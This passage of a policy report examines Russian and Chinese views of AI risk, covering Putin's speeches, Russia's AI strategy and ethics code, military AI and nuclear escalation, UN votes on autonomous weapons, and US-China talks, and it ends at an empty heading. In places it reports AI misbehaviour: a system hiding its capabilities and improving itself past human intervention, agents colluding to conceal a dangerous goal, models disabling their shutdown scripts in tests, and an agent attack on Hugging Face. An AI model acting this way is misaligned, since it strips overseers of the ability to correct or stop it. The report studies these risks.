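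Putin did not mention loss of control by name. He came closest in the passage on agents, where he asked for a definition of the steps that they "cannot carry out without human control and participation". He also wanted rules for systems in which one agent manages others and assigns them tasks. He gave digital platforms, banks, business associations and the AI Alliance (an industry group whose members include Sber and Yandex) the job of agreeing on the rules among themselves and then proposing them to the government.

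Such a list could prevent accidents if it stopped an agent from moving money or changing a power plant's settings without a person's approval. The context suggests that he was thinking mainly about commerce. According to the business magazine Эксперт, he also asked for legal ways to make contracts with the help of AI, and the insurance is meant to cover agents' mistakes. A legal limit works when the system stays within it and the only doubt is who is responsible, but it does nothing about a model that evades its limits, which is the problem that China's standards committee, TC260, described that September.

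At a meeting on AI in April 2026, Putin also told officials it was necessary to model the main risks and threats from AI systems and work out how to prevent them in time, with special attention to sensitive sectors, according to the news site Life. That request could cover catastrophic failures, but it could equally lead to a study of fraud and power cuts.

### Shrinking grey matter

Outside technology conferences, Putin seems to worry most that AI will make people stupid. In August 2026 he told young teachers and students in Novosibirsk that AI might divide humanity into an intellectual elite and people who only press buttons and whose grey matter gradually shrinks (NeMoskva, *Gray matter is shrinking*, 2026). On 5 October he said that using AI when "the head does not switch on" leads to a bad result, according to RIA Novosti. He also warned his human rights council that thoughtless use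 of AI could make Russians lose everything they value.

The last of these sounds existential, but Putin fears the loss of a culture and its habits of thought. Other officials share this worry. Mikhail Shvydkoi, his representative for international cultural cooperation, wrote in September that the degradation of human consciousness was the main threat from AI, according to Vedomosti (2026). Some Western researchers have a related fear, gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back. Putin and Shvydkoi warn that people will stop thinking, but do not go as far as saying they will lose the power to change course.

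In Novosibirsk Putin also asked a young scientist what threats AI posed to people. The scientist replied that the president had nothing to fear from technological change, and Putin said he was not afraid, according to a later summary by Channel Five (2026). One conversation is weak evidence of what he hears in private. It still contrasts with China, where Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed the Politburo, later warned publicly about loss of control.

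### Stronger warnings for foreign audiences

Putin used much darker language at the Valdai club on 1 October 2026, eight weeks before AI Journey. Vedomosti quotes him as saying that technology was taking the possibilities of "universal annihilation" to a new level, through military conflict, rapid damage to the environment or "the loss of control over technological processes already launched". He was talking about technology in general, as Xi Jinping was when he raised loss of control at a Politburo session that January.

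According to Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026), the government's newspaper, Putin claimed later in the speech that there was already a recorded case of AI making a decision based on "its own understanding of expediency". He added that this concerned both civilian and military uses, and that algorithms would take on more and more responsibility. He may have had in mind the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July, or a weapon that chose its own target. Either way, this is the clearest sign that Putin has come across the idea of AI acting against people's wishes. He also said that nobody can stop technical progress, but that people need to understand its consequences.

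Putin gave the example of a false alarm in September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly suspected a fault. If AI had been in Petrov's place, Putin said, things might have turned out differently, RTVI (2026) reported. An accidental nuclear war would be a catastrophe by any definition, and an AI could start one without being superintelligent if it acted on a false alarm that a cautious person would question. Putin called the limits on using AI in security "a question of humanity's survival" and asked for an honest professional discussion between countries, according to Life.

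Several Russian headlines about the speech concerned another danger, "digital totalitarianism". Putin said that experts increasingly feared algorithms tuned to make everybody alike, and he compared the result to the totalitarian societies of the past. Kommersant (2026) connected the phrase with social scoring and mass surveillance. A worldwide dictatorship that AI made impossible to overthrow would count as an existential catastrophe, because humanity would survive but lose its future. But Putin called digital totalitarianism a dead end like its predecessors, which did not last. He also seemed to have foreign algorithms in mind, and he did not mention his own government's use of surveillance.

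Russian diplomats have said similar things. In September 2025 Dmitry Polyansky, then Russia's deputy ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that an AI race could threaten the existence of humanity. He had been far more dismissive in July 2023, at the Council meeting where Zeng Yi warned of human extinction. Polyansky doubted that the Council should be discussing AI at all, and said specialists first needed years to study it elsewhere.

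He may have become more worried, since AI had improved a great deal. But the way speakers at the Council described AI had also changed. At the 2025 debate, speakers said that the misuse of AI or its use as a weapon could be "an existential threat to humanity", according to the United Nations' *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It*. A Russian diplomat who used the phrase was expressing a consensus view, and he would have drawn more attention by refusing to use it.

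Russian diplomats have a further reason to condemn the AI race, because the countries that would have to slow down are mainly the United States and China. Warning of catastrophe at home would be harder. Putin says that AI can help Russia overcome its ageing population and shortage of workers, and he has told ministers and companies to spread it as fast as they can. If he also told them that AI might end humanity, he would have to explain why they should still adopt it quickly.

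The institutions also differ. The foreign ministry oversees Russia's speeches at the UN, where the subject is war and peace, while economic officials and large companies run AI policy at home. Sber, for example, helped draft the national strategy. Diplomats' statements and domestic policy can therefore differ without anyone lying. Putin's two speeches show this contrast as clearly as Polyansky's does, since he spoke of annihilation to foreign policy experts and of insurance to bankers.

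### The strategy, the code and the draft law

In October 2019, Putin approved Russia's National Strategy for the Development of AI, which runs to 2030. The strategy describes "universal (strong)" AI as able to think, interact and adapt as a person does. It calls building such AI a hard scientific problem and accepts that a solution could have negative as well as good consequences, because of the social and technological changes it would bring, but it does not specify those consequences. It also lists strong AI among the goals of the advanced research methods it wants Russia to pursue.

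The February 2024 revision was a response to systems like ChatGPT. According to Pogled.info, it added requirements for sovereign generative models and computing power. It also officially defined "trusted" AI as technology that meets security standards, avoids discrimination and does not harm people, society or the interests of the state. "Trusted" therefore covers political loyalty as well as safety, as the Chinese word *kekong* does.

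In November 2026 Putin ordered another revision, this time with a horizon of 2036, and a national action plan. A presidential commission on AI, which he created in February, is to write both, Эксперт reported. His September instructions instead concern the centralised collection of data for training sovereign models, and the government has until 1 March 2027 to report on scientists' access to programs based on Russian AI. The new text will be a better guide to the leadership's views than the speech. If the commission includes the risk models that Putin asked for in April, and they cover systems that evade control, Russian policy will have begun to address loss of control. If it writes only about sovereignty and adoption, the warnings at Valdai will seem to have been made for diplomatic reasons.

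Russia's AI Ethics Code of October 2021, which the AI Alliance wrote with government bodies, includes a clause on control over the recursive self-improvement of AI systems. The clause asks developers to cooperate in identifying and checking information about ways of creating universal, or "strong", AI and in preventing the threats such systems might bring. It also says the state should control the use of strong AI.

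The code came out a year before ChatGPT and almost three years before TC260's first framework, so its drafters were not repeating a fashionable foreign worry. They must have known the argument that a self-improving system could escape the control of the people in charge of it. Sber, Yandex and other large companies signed the code. This is strong evidence that at least some people in Russian AI have heard of the danger.

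The clause is weak evidence that anybody acted on it. The code is voluntary and applies only to civilian systems, and the clause requires no tests and sets no threshold at which a developer must stop. If a company had reported a worrying result to its competitors, that would be evidence of cooperation in checking information, but no such report has become public. State control also differs from human control. A government in charge of a strong AI might use it more carefully than a company would, or might use it against its enemies, and could lose control of it as easily as a company could.

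Russia's draft basic law on AI deals with more ordinary matters. It would require high-risk systems to be registered and create criminal liability for misuse, according to an expert at *Artificial Intelligence in the Context of International Security* (2025), a seminar that the Moscow security think tank PIR Center held with MGIMO, the university that trains Russia's diplomats. She approved of Russia's experimental legal regimes, which let companies test new technology before the legislature has finished the rules for it.

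Registration would give officials a list of systems that they could later subject to safety tests, as China's regulator could. Criminal penalties may deter fraudsters, but they are less likely to deter terrorists and would not stop a system from acting against its owner's wishes. Putin also argued against strict rules in November, saying that Russia should not introduce excessive bans or try to block technology, because that was "simply impossible".

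### Researchers who describe the danger

At the same seminar, in December 2025, Yulia Tseshkovskaya, who sits on PIR Center's advisory board, gave the fullest Russian account of loss of control by someone close to policy. She told the students that an AI system might realise it had surpassed human intelligence and choose to hide the fact. It would then train itself repeatedly, improving faster than people could follow. She said that by the time humanity noticed, "intervening may already be impossible".

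She said this could happen because developers cannot see how a system reaches its decisions, and the system may misinterpret the goals they give it or form intermediate goals that conflict with human values. Safety therefore requires specifying goals correctly, making systems robust against errors and interference, and ensuring that people can oversee them and step in. She said aligning AI with human values remained an unsolved problem.

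A student asked whether several AI agents with different functions might restrain one another and prevent a disaster. Tseshkovskaya answered with an argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the American writer who co-founded MIRI. If one agent formed a dangerous hidden goal, the other agents might detect it even if people did not, and decide to cooperate. Several agents could then be as dangerous as a single superintelligence. Another student pointed out that some public models could already give instructions for making toxic substances, and Tseshkovskaya agreed that biological misuse was a serious concern. She blamed the lack of rules mainly on large technology companies that do not want them.

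Tseshkovskaya knows the Western debate well enough to reproduce Yudkowsky's objections, but she was teaching the debate and did not give her own estimate of the danger. She described "doomers", centrists who want controlled development and optimists who think the fears are overstated, without siding with any of them. In the same talk, she presented the argument that an AI race could be fatal and told the students that states which build AI thoroughly into their government and defence would gain large strategic advantages, which is the reasoning that leads to a race.

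Alexey Turchin has studied the subject in much more depth than anyone else in Russia. He has worked on global catastrophic risks since the 2000s, written a book about them in Russian and translated work by Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. With the American researcher David Denkenberger, he classified the ways AI could cause a global catastrophe. They argued that different disasters become likely at different levels of AI ability. A fairly simple system could do enormous damage as a computer virus or in the hands of a terrorist, before any self-improvement began. A system that was improving itself might kill people to escape confinement or stop a rival. One that had already taken over might pursue a goal that its makers had got slightly wrong.

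The classification is useful because it does not tie the danger to any single account of superintelligence. Someone who thinks machines will never surpass people, as many Russian sceptics do, could still accept the first group of disasters. Turchin, a Russian, has also studied human extinction for two decades without a frontier laboratory nearby, but he writes largely for English-speaking readers and has never spoken for a major Russian institute or company.

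Concern has reached Russia's scientific establishment in a milder form. Alexei Semenov, a mathematician and full member of the Russian Academy of Sciences, reviewed the "singularity" in AI for the academy's journal in *Искусственный интеллект в обществе* (2023) and covered that year's main public documents expressing alarm about AI. He is more hopeful than those documents, since he sees revolutions in information technology as extensions of the human personality. Treating AI as part of ourselves makes it hard to see it as a rival, and so obscures much of the alignment problem. The article shows that members of the academy could read about the Western warnings within months.

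### Researchers with other priorities

Other Russian academics think it is too early to worry about machines escaping control. The researcher Aleksandr Khomyakov was the invited speaker at a seminar on the unexpected threats of AI at HSE University's Laboratory of Transcendental Philosophy in Moscow. According to HSE University's *Why Badly Trained AI Is a Bigger Threat Than a Robot Uprising*, humanity does not have to fear a machine uprising "just yet" at the present level of development, and the nearer dangers are badly trained systems in important fields and attempts to use AI to control people's lives.

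That doubt is about timing, much like the one in the CAICT report from China. It depends on how good the technology is, so it needs revisiting as models improve. "Robot uprising" also poorly describes what alignment researchers fear. The models that disabled their own shutdown scripts in recent tests were trying to finish a task, not rebelling. A badly trained system in charge of something important may therefore be the first stage of the problem that participants in the seminar put off.

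Russian computer scientists mostly approach AI risk through "trusted AI". The Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, part of the Academy of Sciences, has run a research centre with that name since 2021. Its specialists try to protect models from poisoned training data and from inputs altered to cause errors, and they fix weaknesses in the software libraries that developers use to build AI. In 2024 the institute helped found a consortium on AI security with Russia's Academy of Cryptography.

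The choice of partner indicates that the work is meant to protect models from attack. Cryptographers worry about an enemy who tampers with a system, and "trusted" here means that no intruder can make the model misbehave. This research could still reduce catastrophic risk, because a model that runs part of a power grid has to withstand hackers. It does not cover whether an untouched model would pursue goals that its makers never intended. Western security laboratories do a lot of the same work, so Russia differs mainly in lacking an equally large group that studies alignment.

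Some Russian research is relevant to AI safety but isn't called that. In 2025 researchers at AIRI, a Moscow institute founded with Sber's support, and several partners searched a DeepSeek reasoning model for the internal features that become active when it reflects or expresses uncertainty. They found that strengthening some of these features changed how the model reasoned. Detecting a deceptive model would require tools like these, but the researchers may only have wanted to know why reasoning models work so well.

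### What the companies reveal

Sber and Yandex, which make Russia's best-known language models, have made few statements about catastrophic risk beyond the Ethics Code. No Russian company signed the safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, so none has promised a framework for severe risks that outsiders could ask to see. The Future of Life Institute does not grade any Russian company in its index.

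When one of the students asked whether Russia had a broad debate on AI regulation like the Western one, Tseshkovskaya said that it had a debate, but a "more closed" one. It took place inside the AI Alliance, which wrote the official concept for regulating AI until 2030, and large technology companies had put their own proposals into the Alliance's white paper. She said that Russian developers speak in public less often, which makes the discussion look smaller than it is.

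She may be right, but the debate she describes is about regulation, and companies can negotiate for years over liability and access to data without mentioning catastrophe. Outsiders also can't check what people in a closed discussion believe. The companies that would have to obey the rules are writing the proposals, so the papers that are published will tend to play down any danger that could justify strict limits.

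Sber's conference shows which subjects the company presents to the president. The Kremlin's *AI Journey international conference* (2024) describes how Sber's chief executive, German Gref, accompanied Putin around an exhibition of generative AI in December 2024, where staff demonstrated the GigaChat model and Sber's smart devices. Two years later the conference programme covered practical uses of AI, its effects on the economy and society, and prospects for scientific discovery. A company presenting its products to its main owner has no reason to dwell on how such products might end civilisation. American companies do not usually discuss that risk at product launches either, but they have done so in essays and before legislators, and Sber and Yandex have no comparable record.

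### Why so few Russians speak

The evidence above consists of one long-serving specialist, a handful of academic events and articles, a clause in a voluntary code and the president's speeches. It refutes the claim that educated Russians do not know the arguments, but it does not show how many accept them. Polls do not help much either, including one reported by Lenta (2026) in which 80% of Russians said that AI should assist people in important matters without deciding for them.

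The shortage of frontier models explains part of the silence. Zilan Qian suggests that people in Chinese laboratories see less alarming behaviour when their systems are weaker, and this should apply even more to Russia. Tseshkovskaya told the seminar that Russia was concentrating on basic technological problems and on getting more computing power. Engineers doing that work have little reason to plan for a system that could outwit them. But this explains the silence of companies better than that of scholars, since Fang Bingxing published his warning in 2020, when Chinese models were far from the frontier, and Turchin began even earlier.

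Emigration has probably removed some people who would otherwise have joined Russia's debate about AI risk. Many programmers left after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, condemned the war in 2023, and its parent company sold the Russian business in 2024. More than a thousand employees outside Russia stayed with the parent, which now sells AI computing power from Amsterdam under the name Nebius. A researcher who moved to the Netherlands or Israel and worries about catastrophe counts as a Dutch or Israeli voice. Nobody knows whether those who left were more worried about AI than those who stayed, so emigration can explain why the debate is smaller but not why it has the content it does.

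Isolation also matters. Yao, Zhang and Zeng developed their positions in public alongside Western colleagues, in dialogues where they were asked to sign joint statements. Russian scientists have had no such series of meetings, and Russia has been absent from most of the AI summits. Some contact remains, however. Anna Abramova, who directs MGIMO's AI centre, served with Zeng Yi on the UN's advisory body on AI and attended the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, according to MGIMO AI Centre's *Anna Abramova Takes Part in the International India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Russians can also read everything published in English, so they mainly lack occasions for Western organisers to ask for their opinions and publish them.

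Limits on speech are harder to assess. After Putin's 2024 Valdai speech, the education ministry rewrote a school lesson so that older pupils, including 14-year-olds, could study his words on AI, among them the line that it is "impossible to ban". Meduza's *Russian authorities rush out new ‘patriotic’ lesson for high schoolers* (2024) reports that the government had never before changed the course during a term in response to a speech. A professor who called for a ban on superintelligence would be contradicting what the state teaches in schools.

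Yet Russians can discuss extinction publicly. PIR Center published its seminar, HSE put its discussion on its English website, and the president talks about annihilation. Censorship is much more likely to stop a Russian from criticising the army's use of AI, the surveillance of citizens or the national strategy. It would therefore leave abstract arguments about superintelligence in the public record but remove practical demands that Russia do something differently. The record roughly fits that pattern, but it would look the same if Russian researchers found the argument interesting but remote. Only confidential interviews, with researchers in Russia and those who have left, could show which explanation is right.

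## Chinese and Russian views of military AI

A nuclear-armed state that relies on AI in a crisis could cause a catastrophe even if the AI never turns against its makers. Chinese defence specialists have described this danger in some detail in journals written for their peers, but most still want the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to adopt AI. Russian military thinking is harder to document. Russian diplomats, however, have done more than anyone else to block rules on autonomous weapons, and the United States has recently voted with them.

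### How military AI could lead to catastrophe

The simplest route to catastrophe is an error, such as a system that mistakes an exercise for an attack or a passenger plane for a bomber. Speed makes errors harder to catch. According to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war, or about one every 86 seconds. Planners choose many targets in advance, but at that rate a person who approves each strike may have little time to check it.

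The stakes are highest near nuclear command. The Jamestown Foundation points out that a state can use AI for anything from processing early-warning data to autonomous targeting and still keep people involved in the decision. But those people would be relying on information from the AI.

The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* reports that the 1983 false alarm Putin recalled at Valdai came at the system's highest level of confidence. Stanislav Petrov rightly distrusted the alert, though he had orders to report it up the chain of command at once. The satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as a missile in flight.

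A confident alarm can still be wrong. Suppose that the chance of an attack on an ordinary night is one in a million, that the system never misses an attack, and that it raises a false alarm on one night in 10,000. An alarm is then about 100 times more likely to be false than true. In a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack might be one in 1,000, the same alarm is about 91% likely to be genuine, so an officer who dismisses it takes an enormous risk. If engineers make the system more sensitive and false alarms become ten times as common, a crisis alarm is about as likely to be false as true. Better AI could also make false alarms rarer, so its effect depends on what the designers are trying to achieve.

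Johnson, in *Revisiting the stability-instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare*, uses fictional crises in the Taiwan Strait to explore how a limited conflict could lead to an unintended nuclear exchange. A crisis of that kind might develop like this:

1. China holds a large exercise around Taiwan. An American AI system, which has few real invasions to learn from, rates it as probable preparation for an attack.
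2. The United States moves ships and disperses its bombers. A Chinese system interprets these movements as preparation for a first strike.
3. American hackers enter a Chinese satellite network to find out what China intends. The network also carries nuclear communications, so Chinese officers think the Americans are trying to disable their missiles.
4. China's early-warning system reports incoming missiles. If China waits for them to land, it may lose the weapons it would use to retaliate.
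5. The officers now have an alarm, a military build-up and a cyberattack. They treat these as independent signs of an attack, although the build-up and the hacking both began as reactions to the exercise.
6. China's leader has a few minutes to decide and orders a launch.

In this example a human makes the decision to use nuclear weapons, as China and the United States have promised. Specialists already worry about several of the steps. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, uses a Chinese exercise of May 2024 to argue that warnings may arrive faster than people can understand them. Jiang (2026) reports that Chinese strategists fear miscalculation because it is hard to tell who is behind a cyberattack, and that satellite internet has blurred the line between space security and cybersecurity. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward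 to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* adds that China is moving towards launch on warning, or firing before the enemy's missiles land. That gives it more reason to let AI process the data.

None of this shows how likely such a chain of events is. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that AI may not increase the risk of nuclear escalation, because uncertainty about the technology could make leaders more cautious. Petrov's distrust of his computer is some evidence for that view. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, however, says that no current simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, and it recommends precaution.

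### What Chinese defence specialists write

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the fullest account of how Chinese specialists discuss these risks among themselves. Bresnick searched a large Chinese academic database for articles from 2020 to 2022 whose titles or abstracts combined AI or machine learning with terms such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "strategic stability". After removing irrelevant results, he read 130 articles in full and focused on 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. People at the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of these, people in the defence industry 16, and academics at other universities 12. More than three-quarters appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other state bodies.

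Most of the writers Bresnick cites think AI and related technologies could damage strategic stability. They expect more pre-emptive strikes, arms races, and conflicts that are harder to keep limited. One article warns against using algorithms nobody can explain for nuclear command or early warning. Another says people may not be able to control AI systems completely, which could endanger society. Other writers fear that an enemy could tamper with training data, or that soldiers will rely too much on a machine's advice. In Lawfare, Bresnick writes that many Chinese experts fear rapid, uncontrollable escalation, possibly to nuclear war.

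These articles show that some of China's defence specialists recognise the danger, but they can't show how many officers share the concern. Bresnick chose the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, and his search terms favoured people who study deterrence. He also doesn't claim that the authors have any influence inside the PLA. But criticising the PLA can damage a Chinese author's career, so the published doubts are probably sincere.

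Many of the complaints would matter just as much to an army that cared only about winning. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so its engineers lack combat data for training AI. Authors at the Dalian Naval Academy complain that some military data exists only on paper. Others say that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet. Solving these problems would make weapons better but might do nothing to prevent escalation, since a faster and more accurate system could put more pressure on the enemy to strike first.

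The difference between reliability and safety is clearest in writing about nuclear warning. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* cites a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical texts on AI. The Chinese writers mainly wanted to avoid missing a real attack, whereas American military analysts had different priorities. The Chinese priority makes sense for a country with a smaller arsenal, which has more to lose if a first strike succeeds, but a system that misses fewer attacks will usually raise more false alarms. In November 2025, China's National Defense University published praise for a Rocket Force research director who had removed security measures that slowed down command. Chinese experts do know about false alarms, however, and in 2021 one cited the incidents of 1980 and 1983 as a caution in the PLA's newspaper.

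### "Intelligentized" warfare

Chinese military planners call the next stage of modernisation "intelligentization" (*zhinenghua*, 智能化), meaning the use of AI and related technologies throughout the armed forces. Xi told the PLA in 2017 to speed it up. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, then a senior figure in military technology, called it a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. Many of the articles Bresnick read are similarly enthusiastic about faster decisions, more precise strikes and swarms of drones.

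The PLA has also been trying to buy military AI. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of procurement requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, covering AI for command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting. These requests are better evidence of the PLA's priorities than its officers' essays, but a request for targeting software doesn't show how much testing the PLA will require before using it.

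The authors who warn about AI mostly support this programme. Bresnick found that they call AI a "double-edged sword" but still favour developing it, because they think success would give the PLA its best chance of winning. This is close to the racing claim, though the authors are advising a military that they believe is behind the American one. They may also think it reckless to field unreliable systems but prudent to develop reliable ones. The US Department of Defense is also buying AI, although Bresnick notes that it has much the same doubts about untrustworthy systems.

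Their fear of uncontrollable escalation conflicts with older Chinese doctrine. PLA guidance from 2013 says measured escalation can help achieve political goals, which assumes commanders can stop escalating when they want to. It is unclear whether specialists' warnings change official policy. Jiang writes that a Shanghai institute and the Carnegie Endowment jointly warned in 2021 about cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, but that neither government's policy later reflected the warning.

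Some people close to China's security services have similar concerns. AI Safety in China reports that Li Yan, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading national security think tank, named two global dangers in a 2025 interview: loss of control over self-learning systems, and misjudgments between great powers that spiral into confrontation. She spent most of the interview attacking American policy, so her concern about AI did not depend on agreeing with Washington. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, also finds Chinese experts worried that AI could weaken deterrence and lead to nuclear use, even as China pursues capabilities like America's.

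### Russian doctrine and the war in Ukraine

There is less evidence about Russian military thinking. CNA, an American research organisation that studies the Russian armed forces, reported in 2021 that Russian strategists valued AI largely as a way to gain information dominance, which means understanding the battlefield better than the enemy and acting on it sooner. The European Leadership Network (2023) commissioned bibliographies of Russian, Chinese, French and British views on AI in nuclear decisions. All four cover non-governmental experts, so the Russian one is a poor guide to what the General Staff believes.

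Russia has had automation near nuclear command since long before modern AI. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, a partly automatic system for passing on launch orders if an attack killed the leadership. Perimeter can be defended on safety grounds, since a leader who knows that retaliation is assured has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. But it also shows that Russian planners have been willing to accept the risk of a technical failure to reduce the risk of a successful first strike. Chinese engineers who worry most about failing to detect an attack are making a similar choice.

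The war in Ukraine gives both armies a strong reason to use autonomy, because a drone that can navigate and recognise a target on its own can keep working when the enemy jams its radio link. Some of the Chinese authors in Bresnick's study recommend more autonomy for the same reason. In Ukraine, operators increasingly give tasks to groups of drones instead of piloting each one, according to RBC-Ukraine (2026), although manufacturers expect a person to keep making the decision to strike.

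Observers disagree about whether armies already use fully autonomous lethal weapons. Experts cited in IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* see no evidence of this yet. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots says that armies have already tested or deployed such weapons, including in Ukraine, according to HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*. The dispute is hard to settle because a drone that strikes after losing contact with its operator looks the same from the ground as one the operator is steering. A single drone picking the wrong target is a tragedy but not a catastrophe in the sense used here. The larger danger is thousands of drones doing so, or one attacking something connected with nuclear forces.

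### Human control: two promises

In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This required little of either country, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision. The agreement does not limit AI in early warning or targeting, and it has no means of verification. Even so, it shows that both leaders recognised AI in nuclear command as a danger worth addressing.

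Two years later, Trump and Xi apparently went further. After they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by "SI", the administration's term for AI. He added that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (News, *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions*, 2026).

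Bessent is the only source for the agreement, and he described it both as a rule about "any" military decision, which would cover a drone choosing a single target, and as a rule about "major" actions, which would not. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. The Chinese version is more general. Rediff (2026), citing Xinhua, reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xi may have meant weapons, but in July he had used almost the same phrase about AI in general.

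Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. He also said that nobody had worked out enough concrete scenarios in which AI errors start or prolong a war. The two governments have not defined "involved", so an officer who presses a button every 86 seconds might satisfy the agreement.

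The same day, Putin joined Trump and Xi in declaring that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". This formula does not address AI. Soviet and American leaders used it in 1985, and the five main nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, a month before Russia invaded Ukraine.

### Votes on autonomous weapons

The United Nations voting record is more specific than the leaders' promises. The table shows the results of five votes on military AI, in the order for, against and abstaining.

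| Date | Subject | Result | China | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, committee | Autonomous weapons | 164–5–8 | Abstained | Against | For |
| November 2024, committee | Military AI | 165–2–6 | For | Against | For |
| December 2025, General Assembly | Human control of nuclear command | 118–9–44 | Not among those against | Against | Against |
| December 2025, General Assembly | Military AI | 167–5–5 | For | Against | Against |
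| October 2026, General Assembly | Negotiations on autonomous weapons | 163–5–9 | Abstained | Against | Against |

Russia voted against all five. In 2024, only North Korea joined it, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The United States sided with Russia after Trump returned to office.

A government can vote against a resolution without rejecting its aim. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records that Britain and France, like Russia, opposed the text on nuclear command, although both say they keep people in control of their own nuclear weapons. The text called for human oversight of the whole command and communications system "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", a goal that nuclear powers dislike seeing raised.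 If Britain's vote is not treated as evidence of indifference to human control, Russia's should not be either.

The summits on responsible military AI have produced only voluntary texts. China and the United States both endorsed the text from the first summit, held in The Hague in 2023, but the hosts did not invite Russia. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed a longer document, but China did not. Neither country supported the declaration at the third summit, held in Spain in February 2026.

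China's position on autonomous weapons is the hardest to interpret. At the Geneva talks in 2018, it said such a weapon would be lethal, operate without human intervention, be unstoppable once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The last feature recognisably describes loss of control. But hardly any army would want a weapon with all five features, so a ban based on them would leave China free to build nearly any other autonomous weapon. At the Security Council in September 2025, Chinese vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu asked major powers to prevent an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. In The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, a French analyst calls China's stance "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

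### Why refuse binding rules?

Countries holding these positions met at a 128-country conference in Geneva in November 2026. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by objecting to observers taking part, including the European Union. The talks ended early on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to make it binding, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Every decision required consensus, so Russia could stop a treaty that most states wanted.

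Distrust of verification would be a better reason for this than ignorance. Inspectors can count missiles, but whether a drone waits for a person's approval depends on software that its owner can change overnight. A country that obeyed a ban might discover in wartime that its enemy had not. Ignorance is not the reason, since diplomats have discussed these weapons for more than a decade, and Putin himself had asked seven weeks earlier what AI would have done in Petrov's place.

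Russia's public arguments are different. It says existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, The Insider (2026) reports. In 2023 it objected that a General Assembly resolution would undermine the expert group in Geneva, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. By 2026 its delegation was delaying the Geneva talks. A government worried mainly about cheating would be more likely to ask for inspections. The AI resolution that Russia sponsored at the UN in November 2026 left out military uses, CNews (2026) reports.

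The hope of gaining an advantage explains Russia's conduct better. Russia is fighting a war in which drones are very important, and campaigners suspect that it wants to avoid criticism of weapons it already uses. The same motive probably applies to the United States, which proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. In September, according to RBC-Ukraine, American and Russian delegates removed from a draft the requirement that a person check targets chosen by AI before a strike. Diplomats said that in November the Americans at least looked for a compromise, while the Russians negotiated in bad faith. Britain, France, Germany and Japan also preferred a non-binding text, and Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, concluded that "nobody's innocent".

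China told the conference that it was willing to accept a new protocol, Antena 3 reports, a month after abstaining on the resolution that called for negotiations. It may have become more worried about autonomous weapons, or it may have noticed that it could look responsible without having to accept any limits while Russia and the United States were blocking the protocol. Its willingness would be much better evidence of concern if the other two dropped their objections and China then accepted limits on the systems the PLA has been trying to buy.

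## Talks between governments on AI risk

American and Chinese officials held their first formal meeting on AI risk in May 2024 and did not hold another until September 2026. Some former American officials blame the poor results on the Chinese government, which they say treats safety talks as a way to get American technology. But the American government also lost interest in the talks for more than a year, and neither government has yet offered to limit its own AI companies.

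### Geneva, May 2024

Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation at the Geneva talks on 14 May 2024, and brought senior officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. The Chinese delegation was led by diplomats who manage relations with America, from the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. China's AI regulator, the CAC, took part in a supporting role, as did the ministries for science and industry.

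The meeting produced no joint statement or project. Afterwards, the Americans reported that they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese reported that they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. These accounts do not show whether anybody discussed loss of control in any depth. China also wanted the United Nations to have the central role in writing rules for AI. The Americans did not endorse this and avoided words such as "rules" and "standards".

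*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from AI Safety in China, credits the meeting with the November 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons. Formal talks on AI risk then stopped.

### Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, 2026

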